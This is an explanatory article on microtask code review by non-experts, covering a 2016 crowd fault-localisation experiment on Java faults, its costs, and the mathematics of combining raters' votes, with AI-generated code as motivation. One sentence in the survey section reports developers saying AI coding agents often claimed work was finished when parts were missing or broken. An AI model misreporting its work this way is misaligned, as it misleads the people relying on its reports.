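# Splitting code review into small repeated checks by non-experts, and whether this catches faults in AI-written code

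## Code review, microtasks and why AI-written code raises the question

In code review, a second person reads a change to a program before it is added to the version everyone uses. The programmer submits the changed lines, usually as a "diff" that marks the old and new lines. A colleague reads them, asks questions, and approves the change or sends it back. The work is slow and depends on people who know the code well. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which reviewers struggled most with understanding the change.

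One proposal for reducing that dependence is to split a review into short questions about small pieces of code. Several people who could not review the whole program answer each question, and a fixed rule combines their answers. AI models could also answer the questions. The proposal is more interesting now that AI systems write code faster than anyone can read it.

### Faults, failures and tests

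A fault is wrong or missing code, and a failure is the wrong behaviour it causes. The IEEE, an engineering body whose glossary appears in *Testing Terminology*, defines a fault as "an incorrect step, process, or data definition in a computer program". In a textbook on software testing, Aditya Mathur explains that a fault becomes a failure when the computer executes the faulty code, this puts the program into an incorrect state, and that state reaches the output. A program can therefore contain a fault for years without failing, if the computer never runs the faulty code or the incorrect state never reaches the output.

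A function is a named block of code that receives inputs and returns a result. For example, a function could calculate the price of a museum ticket. Adults pay 20 euros, children under 12 pay 10, visitors aged 65 or over pay 12, and members get 10% off.

```
1   def ticket_price(age, is_member):
2       price = 20
3       if age < 12:
4           price = 10
5       elif age > 65:
6           price = 12
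7       if is_member:
8           price = price * 0.9
9       price = round(price, 2)
10      return price
```

The fault is in line 5. There, ">" means strictly greater than, so a visitor who is exactly 65 pays the full 20 euros. The failure happens only when a visitor is that age.

A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Tests for visitors aged 8, 30 and 70 would all pass here, so line 5 is a silent defect, meaning a fault in code that runs and passes the visible checks. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show ...". That is slightly too strong because, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, tests do rule out failures on the inputs they cover, and where the possible inputs are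 few, one can try them all. For ages 0 to 120, with and without membership, the ticket function has 242 possible inputs, which a computer could run in an instant. But somebody would still have to supply the right price for each, and a programmer who misread "65 or over" as "over 65" would write a test that the faulty code passes. Most real functions also take text, dates or whole files, which have too many possible values to try them all.

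### One function, three questions

A microtask is a self-contained piece of work that one person can finish in minutes without knowing the whole project. Here the microtask is to answer one question about one fragment, meaning the few lines of code that the question covers. The ticket function might give three:

1. Lines 3–4 should charge children under 12 a price of 10. Is there a fault in these lines?
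2. Lines 5–6 should charge visitors aged 65 or over a price of 12. Is there a fault in these lines?
3. Lines 7–8 should take 10% off the price for members. Is there a fault in these lines?

The correct answers are no, yes and no. A rater is any person or AI model that answers the questions. A non-expert is a rater who could not reliably review the whole program alone. This definition is broad, and many of the "non-experts" in the research can program. Replication is the number of different raters who answer the same question.

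Suppose five raters answer each question. One answers "yes" to the question about children, four to the question about older visitors and none to the question about members. An aggregation rule turns each set of five answers into a verdict. A majority rule flags only lines 5–6. A rule that flags a fragment after one "yes" also sends lines 3–4 to a programmer, even though they are correct.

Two rates measure the raters' accuracy. The hit rate is the probability that a rater says "yes, there is a fault" when there is one, and the false-alarm rate is the probability of that answer when there is none. In this invented case, four of the five answers about the faulty fragment were "yes", which suggests a hit rate of 80%, and one of the ten answers about the sound fragments was "yes", which suggests a false-alarm rate of 10%. Fifteen answers are far too few to estimate either rate reliably.

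The results also depend on framing, which covers everything a rater is told and asked: the wording, the focus, the evidence shown and the answers allowed. Each question above states the museum's rule. Without that rule, even an expert programmer looking at `age > 65` could not tell whether a 65-year-old should get the lower price.

### Where the idea comes from

Crowdsourcing projects had used microtasks to translate and proofread text before anyone tried to write programs with them. *Microtask Programming* (2014), by LaToza, Towne and colleagues, tested whether a crowd could program this way, using an online system called CrowdCode. A client describes the functions a small library should contain and the types of data they handle. CrowdCode then generates the microtasks: sketch or write a function, list cases worth testing, turn one of those cases into a test, look for an existing function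 to reuse, or repair code that fails a test. Each worker sees one function at a time. Someone who runs out of time or ideas can leave a plain-language sketch of the missing part for the next worker to continue.

Debugging was difficult because a test of one function can fail due to a fault in another function that it calls. CrowdCode lets the worker overwrite the value that the other function returned and run the tests again. If the worker submits the correction, the system turns it into a new test of the other function, and a different worker continues the search there. A crowd can therefore trace a fault through a program that no single worker has seen in full, but only if it starts from a failing test, so this method can't trace a defect that makes no test fail.

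Twelve participants, all with or working towards graduate degrees in computing or a related field, used the system to write rules for the game of checkers. In 14.25 person-hours they completed 265 microtasks and wrote 480 lines of code and 61 tests, but did not finish the game. In a later journal study, *Microtask Programming*, LaToza, Di Lecce and colleagues had 14 developers complete 1,008 microtasks on part of a drawing program. This version of CrowdCode added review as a separate microtask. One other worker rated each contribution from one to five stars, and work rated three or lower went to somebody new with the reviewer's explanation.

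Reviewing took 37% of the time the developers spent on submitted work, and a typical review lasted under a minute and a half. Reviewers caught typing errors, missing or wrong tests, and misused functions and data types, so quick checks of small pieces find some real faults. But these reviewers had computing degrees and an average of four years in industry, and each piece got one reviewer instead of several. The paper also doesn't count the faults they missed, so readers can't work out what share they caught.

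The main difficulty in this work is lack of context. In the 2014 version of *Microtask Programming*, one participant liked having "to keep less context in my head", while others found the missing context a burden and wanted to know more about the rest of the program. In the journal study, the people writing a function and the people writing its tests worked separately from the same short description and sometimes read it differently. Workers misread the specifications in 12 of the issues they reported, and other misreadings came to light only when the tests ran. *Crowdsourced Behavior-Driven Development* (2019), on a related system, describes the same tradeoff, in which developers who do not see the complete program have less to learn before they can contribute but are more likely to go off track.

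In *A Vision of Crowd Development*, LaToza and van der Hoek thought that only trial and error would settle how to balance small tasks against sufficient context. They also doubted that voting on independent solutions, a standard remedy for bad work in crowdsourcing, would suit software, because a programming task has too many different valid answers. A yes/no question about a code fragment avoids this problem because it allows only two answers, so votes can be counted. LaToza and van der Hoek came close to such a question when they suggested that a worker could check one function against a short list of the project's design decisions.

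In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, Aghayi and LaToza randomly assigned 28 developers either to work alone in an ordinary programming environment or to do microtasks in a crowd of seven. The microtask workers made their first contribution after 44 minutes on average, compared with 164 for those working alone, but each got less done, by a factor of 1.3. A panel found no significant difference in code quality, but it judged clarity, simplicity and consistency, not whether the code was free of faults.

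Saito, Iimura and colleagues later took the method to the Japanese telecommunications firm NTT in *Can Microtask Programming Work in Industry?* (2020). In a 2024 follow-up, *How many pomodoros*, Saito and colleagues concluded that engineers can take on microtasks if they can spare a third of their working day. Nearly all of this research studies how people who can already program write programs. It shows that programming work can be split into small tasks, but not whether non-experts can find faults in the pieces.

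### Code that arrives faster than people can read it

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. Fortune (2026) reported in June 2026 that, by Anthropic's own figures, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company put Claude's share of code contributions above 90% for September, and that the daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Code volume is a fair measure of how much there is to review, though not of how much useful work was done. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human review had become the bottleneck inside the company.

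The best recent evidence on how developers elsewhere are coping is a survey of 203 users of AI coding agents (systems that carry out multi-step programming work by themselves), published by Wu and colleagues in November 2026. Of the 202 who answered the question, 140 (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code. Asked separately what makes such code hard to review, 55% cited large changes or changes spread over many files, and 51% cited spotting problems in code that looks plausible. Only 2% said they generally did not find it challenging to review.

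Small questions might help with one of these difficulties more than the other. A rater looks more closely at a plausible-looking line when it is the only thing to judge. Splitting up a change that spans many files makes each piece readable, but it may also separate the parts whose connection is faulty.

To check an agent's output, 63% of the developers compared it with the requirements and 56% inspected diffs. Only 38% relied on automated tests, 21% on another developer and 12% on another AI tool, so most did not get a second opinion. 41% said that agents often reported work as finished when parts were missing or broken.

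Wu and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn contacts and a paid survey platform, and did not aim for a representative sample. The answers are self-reports, so they show that reviewers feel outpaced but don't measure how many faults get through. In one of the survey's main findings, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved at least one kind of agent action, such as running a command or reading a file, without a close look. No code review can address this, because such an action can do damage without leaving a trace in the code.

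### Four premises

There appears to be no published test of the full proposal on AI-written code, but parts of it have been tested, including in a 2016 experiment on eight faults in Java programs. Four things must be true for the proposal to work.

1. Faults show in fragments. A rater who sees a few lines and a statement of their purpose must be able to tell that they are wrong. Line 5 of the ticket function passes. But suppose the museum also lets children under 3 in free. No line of the function mentions this, and none of the three questions would bring it up. Nor would they help if some other part of the program supplied the visitor's year of birth where the function expects an age.

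2. Raters answer better than chance. This means that their hit rate is higher than their false-alarm rate. A rater who answers "yes" to everything finds every fault and is no use at all.

3. Raters' errors are largely independent. If each of five raters overlooks the fault in line 5 for a private reason, such as haste or a slip, the others can make up for it. If all five take "65 or over" and "over 65" to mean the same, they share an error, and fifty more raters who read it that way will not help. How much voting gains depends heavily on which of these situations is the usual one.

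4. The checks cost less than expert review. If a yes/no answer took about 80 seconds, roughly the typical length of a CrowdCode review, fifteen answers would take 20 minutes for ten lines of code. A programmer who knows the project could probably read those lines in a minute or two. So the saving depends on raters who cost far less per minute than programmers do, on asking about only a small share of the code, or on having AI models do the answering.

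## The 2016 experiment on eight Java faults

The closest published test of the proposal used real faults in Java programs. In *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization*, Adriano and van der Hoek (2016) put 129 short questions about eight faulty pieces of code to paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Twenty workers answered each question. Under the best of three rules for combining answers, the workers identified all eight faults and raised false alarms on only four questions. But the workers had a failing test, which a reviewer looking for silent defects does not have, and the answers cost $3,077 for 211 lines of code.

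### The 2014 design

The approach grew out of Adriano and Puri's plan for "crowd debugging", described in *Design of a Question and Answer Approach to Crowd Debugging* and piloted in spring 2014. A developer who encounters a failure uploads the source files that might contain the fault. Software splits the files into methods (the Java name for functions) and finds the loops, parameters, conditions, calls to other methods and return statements in each one. For each of these, it fills in a template question with the relevant name and line number. Workers read a bug report and one method, then answer "yes", "probably yes", "I can't say", "probably no" or "no". A panel shows the developer how many answers each question has and how much the workers disagree. The developer then decides where to look or whether to wait for more answers, with no set rule for combining them.

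Adriano and Puri wanted to know which faults a person can recognise from source code alone, so that they could write the templates. They went through 253 bug reports for Mylyn, a Java application, and found 26 such faults, about one in ten. Recognising the others also required knowing the values variables take while the program runs, the result each method should give, or the state of data that several methods share. The reports came from one application, and the two researchers sorted them themselves. Still, the low share counts against the premise that faults are visible in fragments of code, especially since they had limited the search to bugs whose fix touched a single file.

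For the first pilot, the researchers wrote a piece of code with planted faults and a bug report giving the expected and actual output. Seventeen developers answered ten questions about the code, and all of them located the faults. The researchers then revised the templates and asked five developers six new questions about the same code, and they also located the faults.

The developers' complaints are more informative than these scores. One called a question ambiguous because it asked what a function "can" return, whether or not that mattered to the requirements. Some questions joined several alternatives with "or", so people had to separate the alternatives before answering. One developer pointed out that everybody had to guess what each method was for, which could mislead them. The museum ticket questions avoid that problem by stating the price rule.

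### Eight methods and four templates

Adriano and van der Hoek replaced the planted faults with real ones from Defects4J, a public collection that stores the faulty code, the corrected code and a test that the faulty code fails. They chose eight faults, each within a single method, from four open-source projects.

| Method | Project | Fault | Lines | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | Joda-Time | missing validation | 23 | 10 |
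| J2 | JFreeChart | wrong variable | 7 | 6 |
| J3 | Commons Lang | wrong variable | 23 | 17 |
| J4 | JFreeChart | wrong field | 78 | 37 |
| J5 | Commons Lang | wrong type conversion | 7 | 9 |
| J6 | Closure Compiler | missing condition | 28 | 18 |
| J7 | Commons Lang | use of an empty reference | 12 | 8 |
| J8 | Commons Lang | missing condition | 33 | 24 |

J4 is an example of a fault that a careful outsider can see. The method tracks which time periods have the earliest and latest start, midpoint and end, with a similar block of code for each. In the block for the latest midpoint, two lines read the record of the *earliest* midpoint, probably because somebody copied the block above and forgot to change a name. Spotting this takes no knowledge of the project, but it helps to see the neighbouring blocks.

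The questions came from four templates, which covered loops, conditions, calls to other methods, and variables. Each asked whether there was "any issue" with the named piece of code that "might be related to the failure". The researchers chose this tentative wording to get workers to form hypotheses, and did not compare it with any other. A program generated one question for every loop, condition, call and variable in the eight methods, so nobody could steer workers towards a fault by writing the questions by hand.

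Of the 129 questions, 25 covered a fault. Each fault had about three questions that could reveal it, because questions overlap when, for example, a line is inside a condition that is itself inside a loop. If a fault was missing code, the researchers treated the line that exposed the failure as its location.

### What a worker saw

Joda-Time is a Java library for dates and times. J1 is the method that turns a number of hours and minutes into a time zone. The failing test passed it −2 and −15, to get the zone two hours and fifteen minutes behind universal time, and the program stopped with the message "Minutes out of range: -15". In plain words, the method does this:

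1. If the hours and minutes are both 0, return universal time.
2. If the hours are below −23 or above 23, stop with an "Hours out of range" message.
3. If the minutes are below 0 or above 59, stop with a "Minutes out of range" message.
4. Convert the hours to minutes. If the result is negative, subtract the minutes from it, and otherwise add them.

The worker's screen showed the test, the failure message, the whole method with the relevant lines highlighted, and the code of any methods that called it or that it called. One question was about the condition in step 1. The worker could answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and had to rate their confidence and explain the answer in writing. After submitting it, they could rate how hard the question was.

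The correct answer here is "no", because step 1 works as intended. The fault is in step 3, which rejects any negative number of minutes. Two of the ten questions about this method covered the faulty line.

This fault was easy to locate because the failure message repeats words from the faulty step, so a worker could find it by matching the text, without understanding time zones. Repairing it takes more thought. If a programmer changes only step 3, so that it accepts −15, step 4 converts −2 hours to −120 minutes and subtracts −15. The result is −105, a zone only one hour and forty-five minutes behind. The crowd's answer gives the programmer a relevant line to look at, but the programmer still has to diagnose the fault.

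### Who the workers were

Before starting, people had to correctly answer at least three of five test questions about what a program would output if certain lines changed. About 3,000 people agreed to take part, 1,698 took the test, 648 passed it and 497 completed at least one set of three questions. The questions in a set were all about the same method, and a worker could do at most one set per method.

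Those who passed reported an average of 7.8 years of programming experience, compared with 3.7 for those who failed. The pass rate was 57% among professional developers and 35% among everyone else, mainly students and hobbyists. These raters count as non-experts in the sense that they did not know the projects and might well have failed to review them whole. But they could read code, so the experiment offers no evidence about people who can't.

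The tasks also took more work than their size suggests. Each question covered only a few lines, but a worker had to understand the surrounding method to answer it, so each new worker had to repeat much of the same reading even though the judgements were divided up. Of the 106 people who dropped out and gave a reason, 69 found the work too difficult, and the share who left for that reason rose with the length of the method (a rank correlation of 0.83). Workers took just over six minutes per answer on average, and longer on the first question about a method than on the next two. The average is rough because times ranged from seconds to hours, but it implies that the whole experiment took about 260 hours of work on 211 lines of code.

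### Three ways to count the answers

Adriano and van der Hoek compared three aggregation rules:

- The margin rule flags a question if "yes" answers outnumber "no" answers by more than a set margin. They set the margin at zero.
- The threshold rule flags a question if it gets enough "yes" answers, whatever the number of "no" answers. They set the bar at five out of twenty.
- The ranking rule compares the questions about a method with each other and flags the two with the most "yes" answers. Ties presumably explain why it flagged 19 questions in eight methods and not 16.

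| Rule | Flagged, of the 25 questions covering a fault | Flagged, of the 104 other questions | Faults located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| Threshold | 19 | 17 | 8 |
| Ranking | 15 | 4 | 8 |

Treated as a single rater, the crowd had a hit rate of 52% and a false-alarm rate of 6% under the margin rule, 76% and 16% under the threshold rule, and 60% and 4% under the ranking rule. For these faults and workers, the combined answers were much better than chance.

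The researchers counted a fault as located if the ranking rule flagged at least one of its questions, so the rule could miss ten of the 25 questions and still locate every fault. That standard seems fair, since a programmer needs only one correct flag to find the right place.

The score of eight out of eight is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers picked the settings after they knew which questions covered faults. They tried each rule at a range of settings and chose the one that located all the faults with the fewest false alarms. A loose enough threshold will always locate every fault, because it will flag every question. The number of false alarms at the chosen setting is more informative, and four out of 104 is a good result. By comparison, picking two questions at random from each method would locate between three and four of the eight faults on average.

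A bigger problem with using the ranking rule for code review is that it always flags something. That does no harm when every method has a fault, as in this experiment. In ordinary review, many methods are sound, and the rule would raise two false alarms in each of them. The margin and threshold rules can leave a method unflagged, but the experiment included no sound methods, so it can't show how often they would do so correctly.

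A programmer still has to read the lines that the flagged questions cover. The ranking rule produced a list of 43 lines, ten of them faulty. Most of the other 33 came from correct flags, because a question about a loop puts the whole loop on the list. In the 78-line J4, the programmer would have to read only three lines, two of them faulty. In the seven-line J2, the programmer would have to read four, so reading the whole method would take little extra effort.

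### How much twenty answers added

The researchers also worked out what each rule would have found partway through, when every question had one answer, then two, and so on.

| Answers per question | Ranking rule: faults located | Ranking rule: lines to read | Margin rule: faults located | Margin rule: lines to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 37 | 8 | 44 |
| 2 | 8 | 73 | 6 | 43 |
| 5 | 8 | 46 | 8 | 43 |
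| 9 | 7 | 35 | 8 | 45 |
| 10 | 8 | 43 | 7 | 45 |
| 15 | 8 | 55 | 7 | 42 |
| 20 | 8 | 43 | 7 | 41 |

Under the ranking rule, the first 129 answers, which 35 workers gave in a little over seven hours, located seven of the eight faults. Another 2,451 answers located the eighth. Under the margin rule, one answer per question located more faults than twenty answers per question did.

That doesn't prove one answer is enough. The figures follow the order in which answers happened to arrive, and a different 35 workers might have done much worse. With one answer each, questions can only have one "yes" or none, so there is hardly anything to rank. What the extra answers seem to have bought is stability. Up to nine answers per question, the ranking rule went back and forth between seven and eight faults, and from ten onwards it located all eight every time. (A chart in the same paper puts the number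 needed for J5 at 14.)

Stable results took days to collect. Every question had ten answers after 77.5 hours and twenty after about 154 hours. Three quarters of the answers came in during the first two days, after which few willing workers remained.

J6 is a missing condition in the Closure Compiler method that writes numbers into the compiler's output. It is the fault that the margin rule missed even with all twenty answers. The threshold rule located it only when the twentieth answer arrived, which means that even the best of its three questions had drawn just five or six "yes" answers. Most workers who looked at the right lines did not see the problem. They seem to have made the same error, so asking another twenty workers of the same kind would probably have produced the same result.

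The ranking rule still located J6, because the other questions about that method got "yes" answers even less often. So a minority of "yes" answers can be useful when compared with the answers about the surrounding code. But the comparison only works this well for someone who already knows that the method contains a fault.

### Filtering workers, answers and questions

Adriano and van der Hoek then tested whether using only part of the data would have given better results than using all of it. They filtered workers by quality, using test scores, profession and experience, and also tried filters based on the answers or the questions. The table lists some of the filters that still located all eight faults. Precision is the share of flagged questions that covered a fault.

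| Answers kept | Number of answers | Precision | Lines to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,580 | 79% | 43 |
| Only workers with a perfect test score | 1,121 | 94% | 51 |
| All except those rated hard (4–5 out of 5 by lower-scoring workers, 5 by those with perfect scores) | 1,868 | 88% | 42 |
| All except the fastest | 2,395 | 78% | 41 |
| All except those with the shortest explanations | 1,879 | 70% | 57 |
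| All except those on conditions longer than three lines | 2,280 | 77% | 34 |

Keeping only the workers with perfect scores nearly eliminated false alarms but gave the programmer more lines to read. Precision is calculated per question, and one question can cover many lines, so a correct flag on a long condition raises precision but also adds a dozen lines to the list. Dropping the questions about long conditions produced the shortest list of any filter, with 34 lines, 24 of them fault-free.

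That filter is also practical, because a requester can see how long a condition is before paying anybody and could leave out those 15 questions. It also fits the finding that workers were less accurate on conditions that covered more lines, though that correlation was weak (−0.26) and only just statistically significant.

Most signs that an individual answer was correct were weak. Among the first answers in a set, the fastest quarter were right 61% of the time, the middle half 68% and the slowest quarter 64%. Answers with the shortest explanations were right 56% of the time, and the others about 65%. Years of experience correlated weakly with accuracy, and filtering by experience missed at least one fault. Removing students raised precision slightly, to 81%, but lengthened the list to 56 lines.

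Workers' own difficulty ratings were more useful, at least for the less experienced. When undergraduates gave a question the highest difficulty rating, they were right 31% of the time, compared with 69% for professional developers who gave the same rating.

A worker who answered "no" to every question would have been right 81% of the time without finding any faults, so these accuracy figures are easy to misread. Hit and false-alarm rates for each group of workers would have been more helpful.

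Adriano and van der Hoek tried many combinations and found 30 groups of workers or answers that located all eight faults. With only eight faults, whether a filter passes depends on one or two questions, and a difference between 41 and 43 lines is not meaningful. The researchers acknowledge that a filter may work only on the data it came from. The two filters that look worth testing again are a perfect score on a short entry test and a limit on the length of the code fragment.

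### Why this was easier than reviewing code

The failing test showed the workers that a fault existed and gave them the right result for one input. Nobody can judge line 5 of the ticket function without the museum's price list. But the answer is almost obvious if the screen also shows a test in which a visitor aged 65 paid 20 euros instead of 12. The four templates don't state what the code should do. They rely on the failure for that, so they can't be used unchanged to look for silent defects.

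Once there is a failing test, software can also help locate the fault. Statistical fault localisation ranks lines of code by how often failing and passing tests run them, without needing human answers. Adriano and van der Hoek describe it as the closest relative of their own technique, but they did not run it on the eight faults or give the same faults to individual programmers. The experiment therefore shows that the crowd could locate these faults, but not whether it did so better than software or individual programmers would have.

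The researchers also knew which method to ask about. A failing test usually runs many methods, and someone using this approach in practice would have to ask about every one that might be responsible. The researchers also deliberately left out faults that span several methods. To defend their sample, they cite a study in which bugs confined to one file made up 20% to 40% of all fixed bugs. But a file can hold dozens of methods, so the share of bugs confined to one method must be smaller.

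These choices were reasonable for a first experiment, since there would be little point in trying anything harder if a crowd could not locate a simple fault in a method it knew to be faulty. The result applies most directly to AI-written code that has already failed a test, when someone needs to find out why.

### Later work

Adriano continued the research, but there appears to be no full paper on the results and no replication by anyone else. The repository *ML_FaultUnderstanding*, by the GitHub user christianadriano, lists a larger companion experiment with 777 programmers, 5,405 tasks and ten failures from ten open-source projects. The abstract of *Building Causal Inference Models to Predict Fault Understanding*, a talk at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany, mentions a third, controlled experiment with graduate students and programmers from industry.

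In the abstract, Adriano challenges an assumption behind many debugging tools, that a programmer who is looking at the faulty lines will recognise the fault. Most people did not recognise the fault in J6. Adriano used the data to build models that predict when a programmer has identified a fault correctly, then built an algorithm that uses two of these models to count votes and decide the order of the questions. In simulations, the algorithm coordinated hundreds of programmers at a speed and cost that Adriano describes as competitive with a single professional. The abstract gives no figures for this, and a simulation is weaker evidence than a trial with new faults and new workers.

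### What 1,000 lines would cost

The $3,077 equals one dollar for each of the 2,580 answers plus one dollar for each of the 497 workers for taking the test, or $1.19 per answer. The experiment asked 129 questions about 211 lines, or 0.61 questions per line.

At the same rates, 1,000 lines of code would need about 610 questions. Twenty answers to each would cost roughly $14,600, and one answer to each about $730. If a programmer who knows the project reads ten lines in a minute or two, as guessed in the previous section, 1,000 lines would take 100 to 200 minutes. At $38 an hour, the US median that Adriano and van der Hoek use, that would cost about $63 to $127. Even a single answer per question would cost at least five times as much. The two are not equivalent, since a programmer who reads the code once will also miss faults, but the money for twenty answers per question would pay for more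 than a hundred such readings.

The experiment spent $385 per fault, the price of ten hours of programming. The researchers' own estimate is much lower, at $120 per fault, or about three hours of a programmer's time. It is based on the smallest group that located all eight faults, 133 non-students with perfect test scores who gave 836 answers. Their answers and tests cost $969, or $121 per fault. To get that price, a requester would have to know in advance to recruit only such people. The researchers concede that the method might not be worth the money for simple bugs.

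Both figures also depend on how common faults are. These eight methods had one fault for every 26 lines because the researchers chose them for their faults. If 1,000 lines of new code contained five faults, the questions would still have to cover every line. With twenty answers per question, the cost would be about $2,900 per fault, even if the crowd located all five.

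## Combining unreliable answers

Nearly all the answers Adriano and van der Hoek paid for were to questions that someone had already answered. Whether repeat answers are worth the money depends on how accurate the raters are, how often they make the same mistake, and the rule for combining their answers into a verdict. The mathematics is simplest when raters err independently, meaning that one rater's mistake on a fragment doesn't change the chance that the next rater will make it too.

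### Counting votes

Suppose k raters look at a fragment and each says "yes, there is a fault" with probability p. If the fragment is faulty, p is the hit rate. If it is sound, p is the false-alarm rate. For an odd number of raters, the probability that most of them say "yes" is

```
sum of  C(k, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(k − i)   for i from (k + 1)/2 to k
```

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to pick i raters out of k. Take three raters with a hit rate of 0.7. All three notice a fault with probability 0.343 and exactly two notice it with probability 0.441, so the majority flags 78.4% of faults.

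A stricter rule flags a fragment if any rater objects. A fault gets through only if every rater misses it, so the probability of catching it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Under this rule, the same three raters would catch 97.3% of faults. But if each also had a false-alarm rate of 0.2, they would flag 48.8% of sound fragments, compared with 10.4% under a majority vote.

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, used the majority formula to work out when it is worth buying several labels for the same piece of training data. If raters are equally accurate, a majority is more accurate than one rater only when each is right more than half the time, and the gains shrink quickly as raters are added. When raters are right 90% of the time, going from three to eleven adds little. A majority can also be less accurate than its best member. By their formula, three raters who are right 60%, 70%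 and 80% of the time produce a majority that is right 78.8% of the time.

When the hit rate is below one half, adding votes makes a majority less likely to find a fault. With a hit rate of 0.4, a majority of five finds 32% of faults, a majority of 11 finds 25% and a majority of 21 finds 17%, and the share approaches zero as the group grows. The missing condition in J6 had a hit rate below one half, since at most six of twenty workers noticed it. The next section gives hit rates for security faults.

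Such raters can still be useful with a different threshold. In a large crowd, the share of "yes" answers is near the hit rate for faulty fragments and near the false-alarm rate for sound ones, so any threshold between the two rates will separate them. If the rates are 0.4 and 0.1, requiring a majority of twenty raters to answer "yes" finds only 13% of faults. At those rates, requiring five "yes" answers out of twenty, as the Java experiment's threshold rule did, finds 95% of faults and flags 4% of sound fragments.

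### Ten faults in 1,000 fragments

Real code has far fewer faults per fragment than the Java experiment did, and this changes what a flag is worth. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 fragments are faulty, and that raters have a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2. The formulas give these averages:

| Rule | Faults found, of 10 | False alarms, of 990 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 6.0 | 198 | 3% |
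| Any 1 of 5 | 9.9 | 666 | 1% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 9.1 | 260 | 3% |
| Majority of 5 | 6.8 | 57 | 11% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 3.4 | 7 | 34% |
| Majority of 11 | 7.5 | 12 | 40% |
| Majority of 21 | 8.3 | 1 | 90% |
| At least 9 of 21 | 9.6 | 14 | 40% |

With a majority of five, about one flag in nine is right, even though the raters are no worse than before. Sound fragments outnumber faulty ones 99 to 1, so even a 6% chance of flagging each sound fragment produces many more false alarms than there are faults to find. If 100 of the 1,000 fragments were faulty, the same five raters would find 68 faults and raise 52 false alarms, so more than half of their flags would be right. In the Java experiment, 19% of the questions covered a fault, so its 79% precision would not carry over to ordinary code.

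Flags that are right only one time in nine may still be good enough, since a programmer would read 64 fragments instead of 1,000 and come across about seven of the ten faults. If missing the other three matters more than the wasted reading, "at least 2 of 5" is the better rule, though it leaves 269 fragments to read.

The results in the rows for 21 raters look excellent, but getting them takes 21,000 answers, which would cost about $25,000 at the Java experiment's $1.19 per answer. They also hold only if the raters' errors are independent.

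### Weighting raters by their accuracy

A vote count treats careful and careless raters alike. If the requester knows each rater's hit rate and false-alarm rate, there is a better rule. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives it as a weighted vote. The rule starts with the odds that a fragment is faulty, here 1 to 99. Each "yes" multiplies the odds by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Each "no" multiplies them by the miss rate (1 minus the hit rate) divided by 1 minus the false-alarm rate.

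Suppose 1% of fragments are faulty, and raters say "yes" to 60% of faulty fragments and 20% of sound ones. Each "yes" then triples the odds that a fragment is faulty, and each "no" halves them. Three "yes" and two "no" answers raise the probability of a fault to only 6%, while five "yes" answers raise it to 71%. A single "yes" from a better rater, who says "yes" to 90% of faulty fragments and 5% of sound ones, multiplies the odds by 18. Answers from a rater who always says "yes" don't change the odds.

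Usually nobody knows these rates. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them without knowing any of the right answers. Their problem was medical: several clinicians record something about a patient, they sometimes disagree, and the patient's true state is unknown. The method describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true state and a column for each possible answer. Each cell holds the probability of that answer given that state. For yes/no questions, the matrix looks like this:

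| | Answers "yes" | Answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment is faulty | hit rate | 1 − hit rate |
| Fragment is sound | false-alarm rate | 1 − false-alarm rate |

The right answers would give the matrices, and the matrices would give the right answers. Dawid and Skene had neither, so they used expectation-maximisation (EM), which improves a guess at each in turn:

1. Guess the probability that each fragment is faulty, for example from its share of "yes" answers.
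2. Treat those probabilities as if they were fractions of a fault, and calculate each rater's two rates and the overall share of faulty fragments.
3. Use the rates to recalculate the probability for each fragment, with the weighted vote above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Here is a small invented case with three raters and six fragments. The last three columns give the estimated probability of a fault.

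| Fragment | A | B | C | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | 67% | 66% | 66% |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | 67% | 66% | 66% |
| 3 | no | no | yes | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| 4 | no | yes | no | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| 5 | no | no | no | 0% | 16% | 23% |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | 67% | 55% | 47% |

The starting probabilities add up to 2.67 faulty fragments and 3.33 sound ones. Rater A said "yes" to fragments 1 and 2, which account for 1.33 of the 2.67 faulty fragments, so A's estimated hit rate is 1.33/2.67, or 0.5. These two fragments also account for 0.67 of the 3.33 sound ones, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.2. The same calculation gives both B and C a hit rate of 0.625 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4.

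For fragment 6, A said "no" and the others said "yes". The probability of those answers is 0.5 × 0.625 × 0.625, or 0.195, if the fragment is faulty, and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.128, if it is sound. Weighting these by the estimated shares of faulty and sound fragments (44% and 56%) gives a 55% probability of a fault. After one more round, this probability falls below half, so the method overrules the majority.

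The method does so because A agrees with each of the others on three fragments, while B and C agree with each other on only two. It estimates accuracy only from agreement. Six fragments are far too few to establish who is reliable.

When errors are independent, Dawid and Skene's method can be considerably more accurate than majority voting. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) includes a simulation of twelve annotators of mixed quality, with three labelling each item. When annotators erred more often on one class than on the other, as code reviewers may well do, majority voting recovered 79.4% of the true labels and Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.1%.

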